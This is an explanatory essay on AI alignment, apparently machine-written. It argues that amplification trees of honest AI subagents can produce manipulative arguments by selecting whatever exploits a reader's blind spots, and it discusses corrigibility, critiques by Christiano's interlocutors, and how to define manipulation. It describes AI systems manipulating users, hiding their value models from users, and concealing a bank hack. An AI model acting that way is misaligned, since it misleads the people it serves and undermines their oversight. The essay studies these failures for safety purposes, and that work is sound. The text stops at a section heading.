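# Manipulative arguments from trees of honest AI subagents

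## What is an amplification tree, and what is it meant to preserve?

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training AI systems to answer questions that are too hard for a person to answer, or even check, alone. A human splits the question into parts and gives each part to a copy of an AI assistant. The copies may split their parts further, and their answers combine into one answer to the original question. The whole structure is called an amplification tree. Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher who invented the method, hoped that such a tree could become far more capable than any single assistant in it while remaining as honest and helpful as they are. The design may not guarantee that the tree stays honest and helpful, and requests for persuasion help show why.

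Suppose a city councillor asks such a system for a convincing case for a congestion charge. It returns two pages about five cities where traffic fell after a charge was introduced, with the cost per resident and a few remarks from shopkeepers. Every figure is right, and she is persuaded. The pages omit several other cities where traffic crept back within three years, and she rarely asks how examples were chosen. The tree's task was to find a case that would convince her, and this one does so because she doesn't ask why it uses those five cities. No assistant in the tree lied or set out to fool her, and most saw only a fragment of the job. The result is still a manipulative argument, meaning one that wins acceptance through a weakness in the reader's judgement and not through the support it gives its conclusion.

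### Amplification and distillation

Machine learning needs a training signal, a measure of how well the system is doing. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that signal can come from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph. Neither can provide the signal for setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, because no single person can take in enough of the problem to judge an answer. Developers then tend to use a proxy, something easy to measure that usually goes along with what they want. The paper gives the example of user satisfaction. A system that optimizes satisfaction ratings hard enough may keep up false appearances or manipulate its users into rating it well. Avoiding manipulation was therefore one of the original motives for amplification.

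The method replaces the proxy with a loop. It begins with a human expert, H, and a model, X, that at first answers at random. H takes a question, asks X a fixed number of subquestions, one at a time, and then answers the original question. The amplification step combines H with several copies of X into a composite system, Amplify^H(X). In the distillation step, X trains on the composite system's answers until it can give them directly, without the subquestions. H then gets the improved X as an assistant, and the loop starts again.

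In the early rounds the copies are no help, so X learns only the simple answers that H can give unaided. H can then answer somewhat harder questions by breaking them into simple ones for the copies, and X learns those harder answers in turn. Late in training, H mostly coordinates the copies. To reduce the human time needed, Christiano and colleagues also train a second model to imitate how H chooses subquestions and combines answers, and this second model generates the training data for X.

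X is supposed to learn both how to answer questions and what counts as a good answer from the way H asks subquestions and combines the answers. Nobody writes down a goal for X at any point in the loop.

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 links. X learned them almost as fast as a model trained directly on correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. It needed tens of thousands of example decompositions, while the direct method needed tens of millions of worked answers. However, a hard-coded algorithm stood in for the human, and Christiano and colleagues say explicitly that the results don't show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks. The experiments support the claim that the loop can be stable and efficient, but they didn't test its effect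 on honesty, since none of the problems involved a reader to persuade.

### A small tree, and its limit

Suppose a school bursar asks which of two boilers will cost less over ten years. Each node in the tree is one copy of the assistant answering one question. The top node, called the root, receives the bursar's question and asks one node for the cost of boiler A and another for the cost of boiler B. The node working on A asks three further nodes for the purchase price, the yearly fuel bill and the likely repairs over the ten years. It receives £8,000, £2,000 and £1,000, and reports a total of £29,000. The node working on B asks three other nodes the same questions, receives £12,000, £1,500 and £1,500, and reports £28,500. The root recommends B, which is £500 cheaper, after work by nine nodes in all.

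The root never saw a fuel bill, and the nodes at the bottom weren't told that anyone was comparing boilers. This division of labour lets a tree handle a problem too large for one agent, but it also means that each node has only the information its neighbours pass on. If the repair figure for B came from the manufacturer's brochure, and the node above dropped that detail when it added up the total, the root would recommend B on a margin that the evidence doesn't support, even though no node had been dishonest.

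Each round of training performs only one level of splitting, so no one lays out all nine nodes at once. H asks X a few subquestions, and X answers them directly because earlier rounds have taught it roughly the answers the lower levels would have produced. Depth builds up over the rounds. If H always asks k subquestions and X learns perfectly each time, then after n rounds X answers as a tree of 1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹ nodes would. With ten subquestions and seven rounds, that is 1,111,111 nodes.

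Christiano gave the endless version of this tree a name in 2016: HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". A human answers a question with the help of copies of the same arrangement, each of which is a human with the help of further copies, and so on down. In the notation of Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Amp(M) is a human answering a question with access to a model M. HCH is then the fixed point of that operation, the thing that amplification leaves unchanged:

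HCH = Amp(HCH)

Training would reach HCH only with unlimited data, an infinitely large model and unlimited time. HCH is still useful because people can reason about what a tree of humans would do far more easily than about what a neural network would do. That reasoning applies to a real system only to the extent that the system imitates the tree well. A trained model also need not work the way the tree did, since it discards the decomposition and may learn shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole.

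### Copying the tree or pleasing it

The loop leaves open how X learns from the amplified system, and there are two main answers.

In imitative amplification, the model learns to reproduce what the human with copies would have answered. For the councillor's request, the training target is the text that H would write after consulting the copies, and the model does better the more closely its own text matches. This version leads to HCH in the limit. It is also close to what Christiano and colleagues ran in their experiments, where X learned to predict the composite system's output.

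In approval-based amplification, the model writes an answer first and the amplified system rates it. The human, helped by copies of the model, acts as overseer, and training pushes the model towards whatever answer the overseer rates most highly. The overseer rates each answer on its own, so training doesn't reward the model for what happens later. Hubinger shows that the limit of this process is generally a different tree from HCH. In this tree, humans alternate with models, with the newest models at the top and the oldest at the bottom. Each model maximises the approval of a human below it, who consults an earlier model that maximised the approval of a human further down, and so on. The process leads back to HCH, however, if the overseer's rating simply measures how close the model's answer comes to what the human would have done before seeing it.

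Both versions belong to the original proposal. The 2018 paper used prediction for its experiments, but suggested that many important applications would probably involve deriving a reward from the amplified system and training the model to maximise it. In both versions, the question at the root of the tree is still the councillor's request for "a convincing case".

### Corrigibility and the inductive hope

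The tree should preserve corrigibility as it grows. Some writers use the word narrowly, for an AI that lets people switch it off. Christiano (2017), in *Corrigibility*, uses it "in the broadest possible sense", for an AI that tries to help its user, is honest, and leaves the user able to step in. Such an AI helps its user find out whether they built the right AI and correct their mistakes. It keeps them informed about its behaviour and avoids surprising them unpleasantly. It helps them make better decisions, clarify what they want, and stay in effective control of their resources. It also makes sure that their AI systems keep doing all this.

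The word "tries" is important in that summary. In a critical post, *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Wei Dai (2018) gave the example of an AI that is asked to make money and hacks a bank, unaware that the user would think this wrong. In a long exchange below the post, Christiano attributed this to a lack of competence. He said the AI would be incorrigible if it hid the hack because it knew that he would otherwise have corrected it. He later added that he had meant a system that helps to the best of its abilities, with no fixed standard of success. Dai had read the 2017 essay as requiring roughly human skill at understanding the user, and Christiano acknowledged that the essay was unclear.

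Christiano gives two reasons to expect a machine to learn this property and keep it. One is that the relevant judgements are easy. A system can predict that people don't want lies without a detailed model of human preferences, and he thinks deciding whether somebody is being misled is much simpler than devising the deception. But his claim is about a judge who has a description of the proposed course of action, and in a large tree a node may have a description of only its own small part.

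His other reason is that corrigibility should be self-correcting. An agent that only roughly understands what its user wants still knows that the user would like it to understand better, so it will help improve its understanding and will want any successor it builds to do the same. Small errors then shrink over time. Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than on a balance beam, because a stumble to either side leads back to the path. He calls the set of starting points from which this works a "broad basin of attraction". He warns at the start of the essay that it rambles, and he describes the argument about amplification as "not at all formal".

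Applied to the training loop, the hope takes the form of a mathematical induction:

1. The first model, which imitates a careful human on simple questions, is corrigible.
2. If the current model is corrigible, then a human working with many copies of it is corrigible too.
3. If that composite system is corrigible, then so is the next model, which learns from it.

Steps 2 and 3 repeat for as long as training runs. If both hold every time, the last model is corrigible however capable it has become. Step 3 can fail if training produces a model that differs from its target in dangerous ways. The councillor's case concerns step 2, where combining honest copies can cause problems even if training has gone perfectly.

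Christiano doesn't claim that step 2 holds automatically. In the exchange under Wei Dai's post he wrote: "A giant organization made of aligned agents can be unaligned." By aligned he meant trying to do what we want. He hoped to preserve this property by induction, but said the argument "isn't trivial". When Dai pressed him on how many copies of one well-meaning person could together end up with different intentions, he compared the tree to a long calculation. A well-meaning person can carry one out line by line and still arrive at a procedure that works towards goals they don't share. He saw two possible repairs. The designers could strengthen the property that passes from step to step, so that nodes must satisfy more than corrigibility, or change the structure of the tree. Christiano had already proposed one such structure in security amplification, which combines agents into a group that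 is harder to corrupt with a hostile input than any one of them.

Groups of current AI models give some support to the concession. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) compares single models with teams of models on 12 tasks, some for an AI consultancy solving business problems and some for an AI software team. Teams of aligned models produced solutions that served the business goal better but were more misaligned than those of a single aligned model. This doesn't refute the inductive hope, because a consultancy with commercial targets is very different from a tree built to answer questions, and nobody had designed these teams to preserve corrigibility. But it does make the good behaviour of the parts weaker evidence about the whole.

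### Where the scheme stands

Christiano developed the idea in essays during the 2010s, and the 2018 paper, written at OpenAI, first implemented it in experiments. Recent work mostly uses it as a point of reference. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites it as one way to produce training signals in scalable oversight, the study of how weaker overseers can supervise stronger AI systems. Debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a human judge, is another approach in this field. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) presents its own method as an alternative for tasks that are hard to break into parts.

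*“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) rejects the training method, iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), as a dead end, arguing that systems built this way would never be powerful enough to matter much. The post tries to keep one idea from the programme, an agent that judges each plan by whether its human supervisor, as they are now, would approve of it. A plan to brainwash the supervisor would score badly because the supervisor, not yet brainwashed, would disapprove. But no human could inspect billions of plans, so the agent needs a learned stand-in for the supervisor, and the post doesn't say what happens when the stand-in and the supervisor disagree.

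Researchers are still studying how to split a task among copies of a model, whatever happens to the full loop. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes an experiment from the same year in which delegating subtasks helped with factual questions and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception. The subtasks identified what a conversation was about, but splitting the task lost the overseer's actual question, which was whether the assistant in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

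## How can honest steps add up to a manipulative argument?

The good intentions of honest assistants can be lost in a tree, much as the overseer's question was in the deception experiment. Christiano gave a short example in his essay on security amplification, which Wei Dai was answering in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*. To decide how to help a user, the root asks one node "What does the user want?" and gets back a description of the user's values. It then asks another "What behavior is best according to those values?" and does what the answer recommends. Both sound like questions a considerate assistant would ask, but Christiano counted the result as accidental incorrigible behaviour.

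### What goes wrong between two harmless questions

The first node's description of the user's values is a guess, but the second node receives it as a fixed target. William Saunders described a possible result in the discussion below Dai's post. Call the user's real values V and the description V\*. If the user saw V\*, they would correct it, and a system working from the corrected values would score lower on V\*. So the plan that scores highest on V\* may include hiding V\* from the user. The second node can return that plan without having concealment as a goal, because the root's query was for the highest-scoring plan.

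Saunders wondered whether the second question might be acceptable if both nodes used the same model of the user, or if the second node optimised only mildly. Christiano thought it was "just not a good question to be asking", however good the model or mild the optimisation. One problem he pointed to is that choosing the best plan according to V\* gives no weight to learning more about what the user wants. An assistant that treated V\* as a guess would sometimes stop and ask the user.

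He also conceded that he had put the example sloppily, because the same question is harmless in other settings. It is a good way to predict which action the user would judge best, and it goes wrong only when the root treats the answer as an instruction. Dai had misread the example, and guessed that more than 80% of readers had been confused too. If people who are looking for the flaw can miss it, a node in the middle of a tree, given only one question, will probably miss it too.

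### Two ways for a group to go wrong

Christiano named two sources of trouble in a group of well-behaved agents, without claiming the list was complete. One is that patterns spread through the group because they are good at spreading. Suppose a report on congestion charges passes up through six levels of a tree, and each node shortens what it receives. A vivid sentence about buses running on time has a 90% chance of surviving each shortening, and a dull caveat about how the bus company measured lateness has a 60% chance. Even if every node writes a fair summary and nobody decides to drop the caveat, the vivid sentence survives all six levels 53% of the time and the caveat only 5%.

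Christiano worried about a more extreme version, in which the patterns that survive become powerful goal-seeking agents themselves. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critique of the scheme, lists a similar risk, that powerful agents will arise inside the system and try to manipulate it. Christiano thought this problem was probably solvable. He wanted to apply security amplification to whole groups, along with reliability amplification, which combines agents so that one agent's rare lapse does no harm. But he said that the tools for analysing such groups were missing and that he found the subject confusing.

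The other source is optimisation that the group itself carries out, as in the two-question example, and he was less optimistic about this one. He wrote that the human in the tree has to understand which kinds of optimisation cause incorrigible behaviour and avoid introducing them, so being sensible isn't enough. A sufficiently paranoid person might manage this today, but he realistically expected it to go well only if theorists first came to understand incorrigibility better. Requests for persuasion mostly belong in this category.

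### Four honest questions about a councillor

The root could handle the councillor's request for a convincing case by asking four things:

1. What does the councillor believe about traffic and charges, and what does she tend to check?
2. Which arguments exist for a congestion charge?
3. How convincing would she find each of them?
4. Which argument has the highest score?

The node with the first question correctly reports that the councillor trusts comparisons with other cities, distrusts computer models and rarely asks how examples were chosen. The second node finds three arguments: a forecast from the city's own traffic model, an economic argument about scarce road space, and a comparison of five cities where traffic fell. The root gives the third question to three nodes. Each receives one argument and the description of the councillor, and they return honest predictions of 5, 4 and 8 out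 of 10. Suppose these predictions are also accurate. The last node reports that 8 is the largest number, and the root writes up the comparison of the five cities.

Every answer in this record is honest. The first node mentioned that the councillor doesn't ask about examples, because a fair description of her would include that habit. The node that scored the five-city comparison gave it an 8 partly because of the habit, but the score alone didn't show that reason. The choice was made at the fourth question, which required only simple arithmetic. The selection therefore came from the structure of the tree, and a manipulator looking for the councillor's weak spot would have followed the same four steps.

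A little notation makes clear what the tree selected for. Let s(a) be the support that argument a really gives to the conclusion, and e(a) the error in the reader's judgement of it. Her verdict is then

v(a) = s(a) + e(a)

and the tree returns the argument with the largest v. Suppose the traffic forecast deserves a 6, but she marks it down by 1 because she distrusts models. The economics deserves a 5 and also loses 1. The five-city comparison deserves only a 4, since it leaves out the cities where traffic crept back, but she overrates it by 4. The tree returns the weakest of the three arguments. If she had judged all of them without error, it would have returned the forecast.

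The problem gets worse when the conclusion is false. No argument for it then deserves a high score, so the candidates differ mainly in e, and choosing the highest-scoring one comes close to choosing the one she overrates most. She can overrate a comparison built from true facts, and whether that should count as manipulation is a separate question.

### When nobody says "convincing"

Banning the word "convincing" doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the councillor asks a factual question, such as whether a charge would still be reducing traffic after five years. To be careful, the root asks ten nodes for an answer with reasons and keeps the one it finds most compelling, much as a conscientious person with ten advisers would.

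No node has modelled the councillor in this version, but the root is also a reader, and it judges which answer is "most compelling". If the root rarely checks how examples were chosen, an answer that rests on well-chosen examples has an advantage over the other nine. The root then believes that answer and passes it on sincerely. This case is harder to detect than the four-question tree. An auditor who went through the four questions would find a prediction about the councillor's weak points and might wonder why anyone wanted it. Here the auditor would find only ten honest answers and the root's honest preference for one of them.

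The effect also compounds with depth. The tree of 1,111,111 nodes described earlier has a million nodes at the bottom. If each bottom node drafts an answer, and every node above keeps the most compelling of the ten it receives, the final answer has been selected from a million drafts over six rounds, although no node read more than ten. Since the nodes are copies of one assistant, they tend to be fooled by the same things, so each round favours answers with the same kind of weakness.

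### How quickly a good reviewer fails

Selection pressure means how strongly a process has picked out a result for scoring high on some measure, and its effect on a fallible reader is easy to calculate. Suppose that the conclusion is false, and that the tree is looking for an argument that claims to establish it. Every such argument contains a flaw somewhere, either a false premise or a step that doesn't follow. A careful reviewer catches any flawed argument 95% of the time, and her success with one candidate is independent of her success with the others. If the tree generates N candidates and keeps the one that does best with her, the chance that a flawed argument gets past her is

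1 − 0.95ᴺ

With one candidate this is 5%. It passes one half at 14 candidates.

We can also work backwards from her acceptance to estimate how likely the conclusion is to be true. Suppose the conclusion starts out equally likely to be true or false. Suppose also that if it is true, all the candidates are sound and she accepts each one 90% of the time. The table shows the probability that the conclusion is true, given that the tree returned an argument she accepts.

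| Candidates | Chance that a flawed argument passes, if the conclusion is false | Chance that the conclusion is true, given that she accepts an argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 10 | 40% | 71% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 50% |

The reviewer is equally good in every row. But with a hundred candidate drafts, her being convinced is almost no evidence that the conclusion is true, because the tree would have found a draft that convinced her even if it were false. If she thinks she is looking at the only draft, she will be about 95% confident when she should be about 50%.

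A better reviewer delays the problem. Someone who catches 99% of flawed arguments has a 63% chance of letting at least one through when the tree tries a hundred, and someone who catches 99.9% has the same chance when it tries a thousand. The risk becomes serious roughly when the number of candidates approaches one divided by the miss rate. To hold the chance at 5% against a million drafts, a reviewer could miss no more than about one flawed argument in 20 million. The 95% catch rate is an assumption to make the arithmetic concrete, and finding out how often real people catch bad arguments would take empirical work.

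Independence is also an assumption, and a doubtful one. Suppose instead that the reviewer accepts any argument on one subject in twenty, because she doesn't understand it well enough, and catches every flaw on the other nineteen. She still catches 95% of flaws on average, but the chance of a flawed argument getting through stays at 5% however many candidates there are. If she catches every flaw on half of all subjects and 90% on the other half, the chance is 33% with ten candidates and levels off at 50% as more are added. A wide search is therefore less likely to get a flawed argument past her when her errors are correlated across all the candidates.

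Errors that cluster around a recognisable feature have the opposite effect. Suppose she misses every biased choice of examples but catches every other kind of flaw, and one flawed draft in twenty is of the kind she misses. She still catches 95% of randomly chosen flawed drafts. But a tree with information about this weakness needs only one draft, and the first of the four questions was designed to find out what she tends to check.

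If the conclusion is true, sound arguments exist, and the search may find one, depending on how rare they are. If half of a hundred candidates are sound and the acceptance rates are the same as before, about 45 sound arguments and 2 or 3 flawed ones pass, so a random choice among those that pass is flawed about 5% of the time. If only one candidate in a hundred is sound, the figure rises to about 85%. A councillor persuaded by a flawed argument would believe something true for a bad reason. That may do little harm in this vote, but it leaves her badly placed when an opponent asks about the cities the argument left out, or when she applies the same reasoning to the next proposal.

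### Langlois's objection

In 2018 Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. His announcement, *Prize for probable problems*, listed obstacles that might defeat it, including kinds of error or malign optimisation that amplification amplifies. In a comment on the announcement, Eric Langlois described how this could happen in ordinary use. He wrote that it is easy and tempting for a tree to turn into a search. A node asks what the outcome of an action would be and how good that outcome is, then repeats both questions for other actions. The search fails if the human might misjudge some of the outcomes.

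In the persuasion tree, the "actions" are arguments, and the quality of the outcome is how convinced the reader would be. Langlois's condition is then certain to hold for a reader with any weakness, because a manipulative argument is by definition one she misjudges. The search covers exactly those arguments on which her judgement is unreliable.

Search is safe when the judge is perfect, and another participant in the thread used AlphaZero to show the contrast with a human judge. AlphaZero is a game-playing program that looks ahead through possible moves and trains on the results, and Christiano had offered it as a special case of amplification. In AlphaZero, a fixed calculation of who has won takes the human's place. It is based on the whole board, it can't be wrong, and the player has no influence over it, so searching further in Go finds better moves. The councillor, however, sees two pages,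 can be wrong, and reads what the tree selects for her.

Langlois concluded that the human in the tree, H, must be very careful to avoid this kind of search. He doubted that anyone could write down the rules H would have to follow, or at least thought it would be no easier than writing safety rules for an ordinary computer. Without such rules, he thought, asking H to do their best would be very risky. He also expected any proof that the tree stays aligned to cover simpler designs too, which would make amplification unnecessary.

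The replies dealt with that last step. One pointed out that Langlois had assumed the early models learn H's values, whereas Christiano wanted them to learn corrigibility. Langlois answered that his argument would work just as well with "corrigibility" in place of "values". Nobody in that exchange disputed that a tree easily turns into a search. That objection is close to Christiano's own two-question example, so it was largely familiar to him. He gave Langlois $3,000 for a different point in the same comment, about whether an outsider could make a tree run arbitrary computations. The largest award, $5,000, went to Dai's post.

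### What the argument needs

This problem arises only when a tree searches widely, scores arguments by the reader's verdict or a prediction of it, and has no node that checks whether the argument is sound. The school bursar's tree added up prices and never ranked rival arguments, so it couldn't have selected one that exploited the bursar.

Without the width, the reviewer sees a single draft, which gets past her 5% of the time. Width is hard to see from outside, because a person who drafts one argument has usually discarded several weaker ones in their head. Distillation hides it further. A model trained on the tree's winning arguments learns to write that sort of argument at the first attempt, so the record of its work contains one draft instead of the tree's hundred.

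If the root instead ranks arguments by how many of their premises survive a check, the search will select the argument that is best at surviving checks, which is much closer to what the councillor wanted. The checkers also have blind spots, so the formula applies to them too, with their own miss rate.

Adding a soundness check to the original tree makes flawed arguments less likely to get through. Suppose a checking node catches 95% of the flawed arguments that the reviewer would have missed. The combined miss rate falls from 5% to 0.25%, and the chance that at least one of a hundred flawed candidates passes falls from 99.4% to 22%. With a thousand candidates, it rises back to 92%. The benefit is smaller if the checking node and the reviewer tend to miss the same flaws. It also depends on how the root uses the report. If the root is still trying to maximise the councillor's score, it will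 use the report to identify flaws and leave in the ones she wouldn't notice.

### Wouldn't an honest node speak up?

A corrigible node keeps people informed, so the node that scores the five-city comparison should add that the choice of cities is suspicious. If it did, and the nodes above it passed the remark on, the councillor would see the warning and the argument would lose most of its power to mislead.

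One difficulty is that the node can't determine how the root will use its answer. It receives only a paragraph, a description of a councillor and a request to predict her reaction. The root could use the prediction to persuade her, or equally to warn her about misleading claims her opponents are likely to make, in which case a remark that the paragraph is misleading would be redundant. The same problem arises with Christiano's own concession. He thought "What behavior is best according to those values?" was fine as a prediction and bad as an instruction, but the node that answers it can't distinguish the two. A node could attach a warning every time as a precaution, but the root would then receive a hundred warnings along with the hundred scores it requested.

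There may also be nothing for any one node to notice. Suppose one node collects reports from cities where traffic fell, and five others each summarise one city accurately. The flaw is that these summaries leave out the cities where traffic crept back, which perhaps came up in another branch under a question about road maintenance. Somebody would have to look at both branches to see the omission.

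These replies are weaker for short arguments, because the node that scores the finished two pages sees the whole text. To predict correctly that the councillor won't ask how the cities were chosen, the node more or less has to think of the question itself, and an assistant that thinks of it but doesn't mention it isn't being very helpful. So the objection holds when the scorer sees the whole argument and understands why the reader would fall for it, but not when the flaw is spread across several branches, or when the scorer misses the same flaw as the reader and sincerely finds the argument good.

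Others may say that the request is at fault, because the councillor asked for a convincing case when she should have asked whether the charge was a good idea. This is largely right for the four-question tree, and rewording the subquestions is one of the main proposed repairs. The objection applies less well to the root that kept the most compelling of ten answers, because there the councillor did ask a plain question and no subquestion mentioned persuasion. Someone would also have to recognise a bad question, but the councillor has no reason to know that "convincing" is a dangerous word to use with this system, and each node is given only one question at a time.

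### Does good behaviour carry over from the parts to the whole?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, raised a more general doubt in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018). He began with a point that Christiano also conceded to Dai, that a system of aligned parts need not be aligned. To explain it, he used a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle but drew the opposite conclusion to Searle's. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for manipulating symbols, and the room produces fluent replies in Chinese. Yudkowsky argued that the room as a whole can understand Chinese even though the person doesn't, so the person's own preferences don't influence what the room says. If the room orders dinner in Chinese, for example, the person's taste in food doesn't affect the order.

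Christiano had described to Yudkowsky a large group of people who each live for a single day and pass messages, with none of them seeing the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". He argued that an agent's good intentions apply to what the agent understands, so if the group understands something that no member does, the members' intentions can't guide it. He asked how agents who could each learn algebra in a day might jointly invent Hessian-free optimisation, a technique for training neural networks that has no everyday analogy. He argued that even if these agents were free to break the rules whenever they saw fit, they couldn't tell whether the invention was being used for good or evil.

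The councillor's tree fails under much simpler conditions than this. Its nodes could all follow an argument about traffic, but none of them knew what the scores were for, so their good intentions didn't carry over to the whole tree, even on a task any town hall could manage. In one respect this makes the persuasion case more pressing than Yudkowsky's example, because it doesn't depend on reasoning beyond the nodes' ability. It is also easier to repair, because somebody could tell the nodes what the scores are for.

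Christiano replied that he had never relied on the principle that a system made of aligned parts is aligned. "Unalignment isn't a thing that magically happens", he wrote, attributing it to specific optimisation pressures in the system. His plan was to build weak agents that do no problematic optimisation internally, combine them in a way that adds capability without adding any such optimisation, and repeat. On this view, it is useful to find the step where the pressure entered a failed tree. This is easy in the four-question tree, where the pressure entered when the root ranked arguments by predicted acceptance. It is harder in the tree that keeps the most compelling answer, where the pressure entered at every level through what looks like ordinary good judgement, but Christiano's plan requires people to recognise it in both.

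Yudkowsky did see one great attraction in the scheme, which was that an exact imitation of a human would, he thought, produce outputs with only the properties that the human's outputs have. Training usually rewards a property that is easy to check, and the result may have other properties that nobody wanted. His example was a program that solves Rubik's Cubes but also manipulates the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. Persuasion has the same structure, because it is easy to check whether the councillor accepts an argument and hard to check whether she accepts it only because it supports the conclusion. But exact imitation doesn't help with the persuasion tree, because a thousand perfect copies of an honest person, arranged around the four questions, would still return the five cities.

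Christiano's remarks on Go are relevant to the root that trusts its own sense of what is compelling. A Go network might play slightly better the longer it runs. Engineers could train a second network to reproduce the result of a long run, let that one run for even longer, and repeat the process. If nothing in the process applies the rules of Go to determine who won, the only check on whether play is improving is the network's own evaluation. Christiano accepted that amplification can't do better than letting a human think for as long as they like. He didn't regard this as a strong objection, because he expected people to converge eventually on good enough answers. That expectation is plausible for errors that come from haste, but much less so for a blind spot that every copy shares, because further thought by the same person won't remove it.

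Yudkowsky also described a problem close to the persuasion case. He suggested that a large enough group of agents might end up searching for whatever most increases its own members' approval. He pictured the members as people of slightly below average intelligence with one day to live, and said he would expect something much smarter, trained to win their approval, to hack them, since people "are not secure systems". Christiano agreed that this could happen, and that "then we're back to square one". He thought their real disagreement was about whether people can break intellectual work into parts without bringing in that kind of optimisation, and he hoped to settle it by finding simple tasks on which their intuitions differed and running the experiments.

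## Can an argument be manipulative if every statement is true and nobody intends to mislead?

The councillor's two pages about congestion charges contained no false figure, and no node in the four-question tree meant to mislead her. In everyday speech, a manipulator is someone with a scheme, so a defender of the tree might call the pages one-sided but not manipulative. Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation requires a scheme. This matters in practice because an auditor who looks only for bad intentions will find nothing wrong with this tree.

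### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most philosophical accounts of manipulation into three rough categories: influence that bypasses reason, a kind of trickery, and pressure that stops short of coercion.

Pressure accounts fit nagging, emotional blackmail, and the doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. They don't fit the councillor's case, because nobody made it unpleasant for her to disagree. They still wouldn't fit if a human adviser had written the pages to trick her, so the absence of intent isn't why they fail.

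Taken literally, bypassing reason means something like changing what people do without any thought on their part, as subliminal advertising is popularly supposed to do. That doesn't describe the councillor, who read the pages and thought about them. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum give a more useful version, defining manipulation as hidden influence that people aren't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The councillor doesn't realise how much the choice of cities affects her, but she could find out by asking, so her case is borderline. The definition also fits nagging and guilt trips poorly, because they can be manipulative but are hard to miss. Some philosophers therefore say that the manipulator's intentions must be hidden, which excludes a tree whose nodes have no hidden intentions.

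Moti Gorin offers another version, in which manipulation is a process of influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". Apart from the word "deliberately", this describes the four-question tree very well, because an argument could rank higher in the tree when the reader makes a mistake as easily as when it supports the conclusion.

Trickery accounts of manipulation usually require someone who means to trick. The most influential, which *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes and then rejects, defines manipulation as an attempt to make someone violate what the manipulator thinks are norms of belief, desire or emotion. Claudia Mills similarly says that a manipulator passes off bad reasons as good ones while knowing that they are bad. But no node in the tree thought the five-city comparison was a bad argument. Other philosophers judge the reasons by an objective standard, whatever the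 manipulator thinks of them. This is closer to the councillor's case, because her confidence in the comparison is too high. But these definitions also tend to require some form of intent. Jason Hanna's, for example, requires the intentional use of non-rational means.

Accounts based on carelessness suit the tree better. Michael Klenk argues that a manipulator influences someone while disregarding whether the method reveals any reasons to them. Marcia Baron says that aiming to get one's way and being reckless about how is enough. Neither account requires anyone to want the councillor to be misled. The root never checked whether any of its three arguments was sound, which is the kind of disregard Klenk describes. A model may not be capable of careless attitudes, but its designers and the person whose work it imitates are.

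The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a closely related case, in which an algorithm tests versions of a website and keeps whichever ones raise sales or votes. The resulting site could have features that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. One response is that manipulation requires no intent. Another is that it does, so the algorithm doesn't manipulate anyone. Others are that the algorithm manipulates only in a looser sense, that manipulation consists in a lack of concern for how the influence works, or that the fault lies with a designer who didn't take enough care. If a manipulative argument is defined as one that readers accept because of a weakness in their judgement, intent doesn't matter. Robert Noggle's recent account, on which manipulation works by inducing a mistake, also emphasises the effect.

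### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) discusses four features that a definition of manipulation might include. It treats each one separately, so we can check which of them the tree has.

Roughly, a system has an incentive to do something if doing it raises its reward in training. It has an incentive to influence a reader's beliefs if its actions can affect its reward through those beliefs. Approval-based amplification creates such an incentive whenever an overseer gives higher ratings to answers she finds convincing. Imitative amplification doesn't create one, because the model does well by matching what the tree would have written. However, Carroll and colleagues point out that a model can also learn manipulation by imitating examples of it, and the tree's winning arguments may be such examples.

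Intent is harder to judge. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective, and they stress that this implies nothing about whether the system has a mind. One test they discuss counts an action as intended if the system performed it, could have done something else, and had no better option according to its own predictions and goals. By this test, the node that predicted a score of 8 didn't intend to persuade the councillor, because it only answered a question. But the tree as a whole passes, because it returned the five-city comparison when two other arguments were available and its own predictions ranked the comparison highest. In this sense the tree intended her to agree, although it didn't intend her to be wrong. The tree that keeps the most compelling of ten drafts fails the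 test, because nothing in it predicts her reaction.

A definition of manipulation that doesn't require intent risks including accidents. Carroll and colleagues imagine a system that does something covert and harmful once, while trying out different actions. The four-question tree would return whichever argument scored best with its reader, even if she had a different blind spot, so its result isn't an accident of this kind.

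Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it, because influence that someone knows about and agrees to is just persuasion. The councillor knew the pages were meant to convince her, because she had asked for a convincing case, but she didn't know that the tree would describe her checking habits and then favour an argument that got past them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation more narrowly, as covertly steering users towards an objective hidden from them. The councillor's case hardly meets this definition, since she set the objective herself. But if she forwards the pages to a colleague without mentioning her request, the colleague won't know the objective.

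According to one definition Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms a person if she would have been better off on balance without it, so harm depends partly on luck. If the charge turns out well, the pages did not harm the councillor by this definition, even though she had a bad reason for her vote.

None of these features requires a false statement. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to stop you boarding a plane and tells you about real recent crashes. They treat deception as a special case of manipulation in which the deceiver intends to cause a belief that he thinks is false. Under that definition, the pages could be manipulative without being deceptive.

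### Eight reports out of twenty

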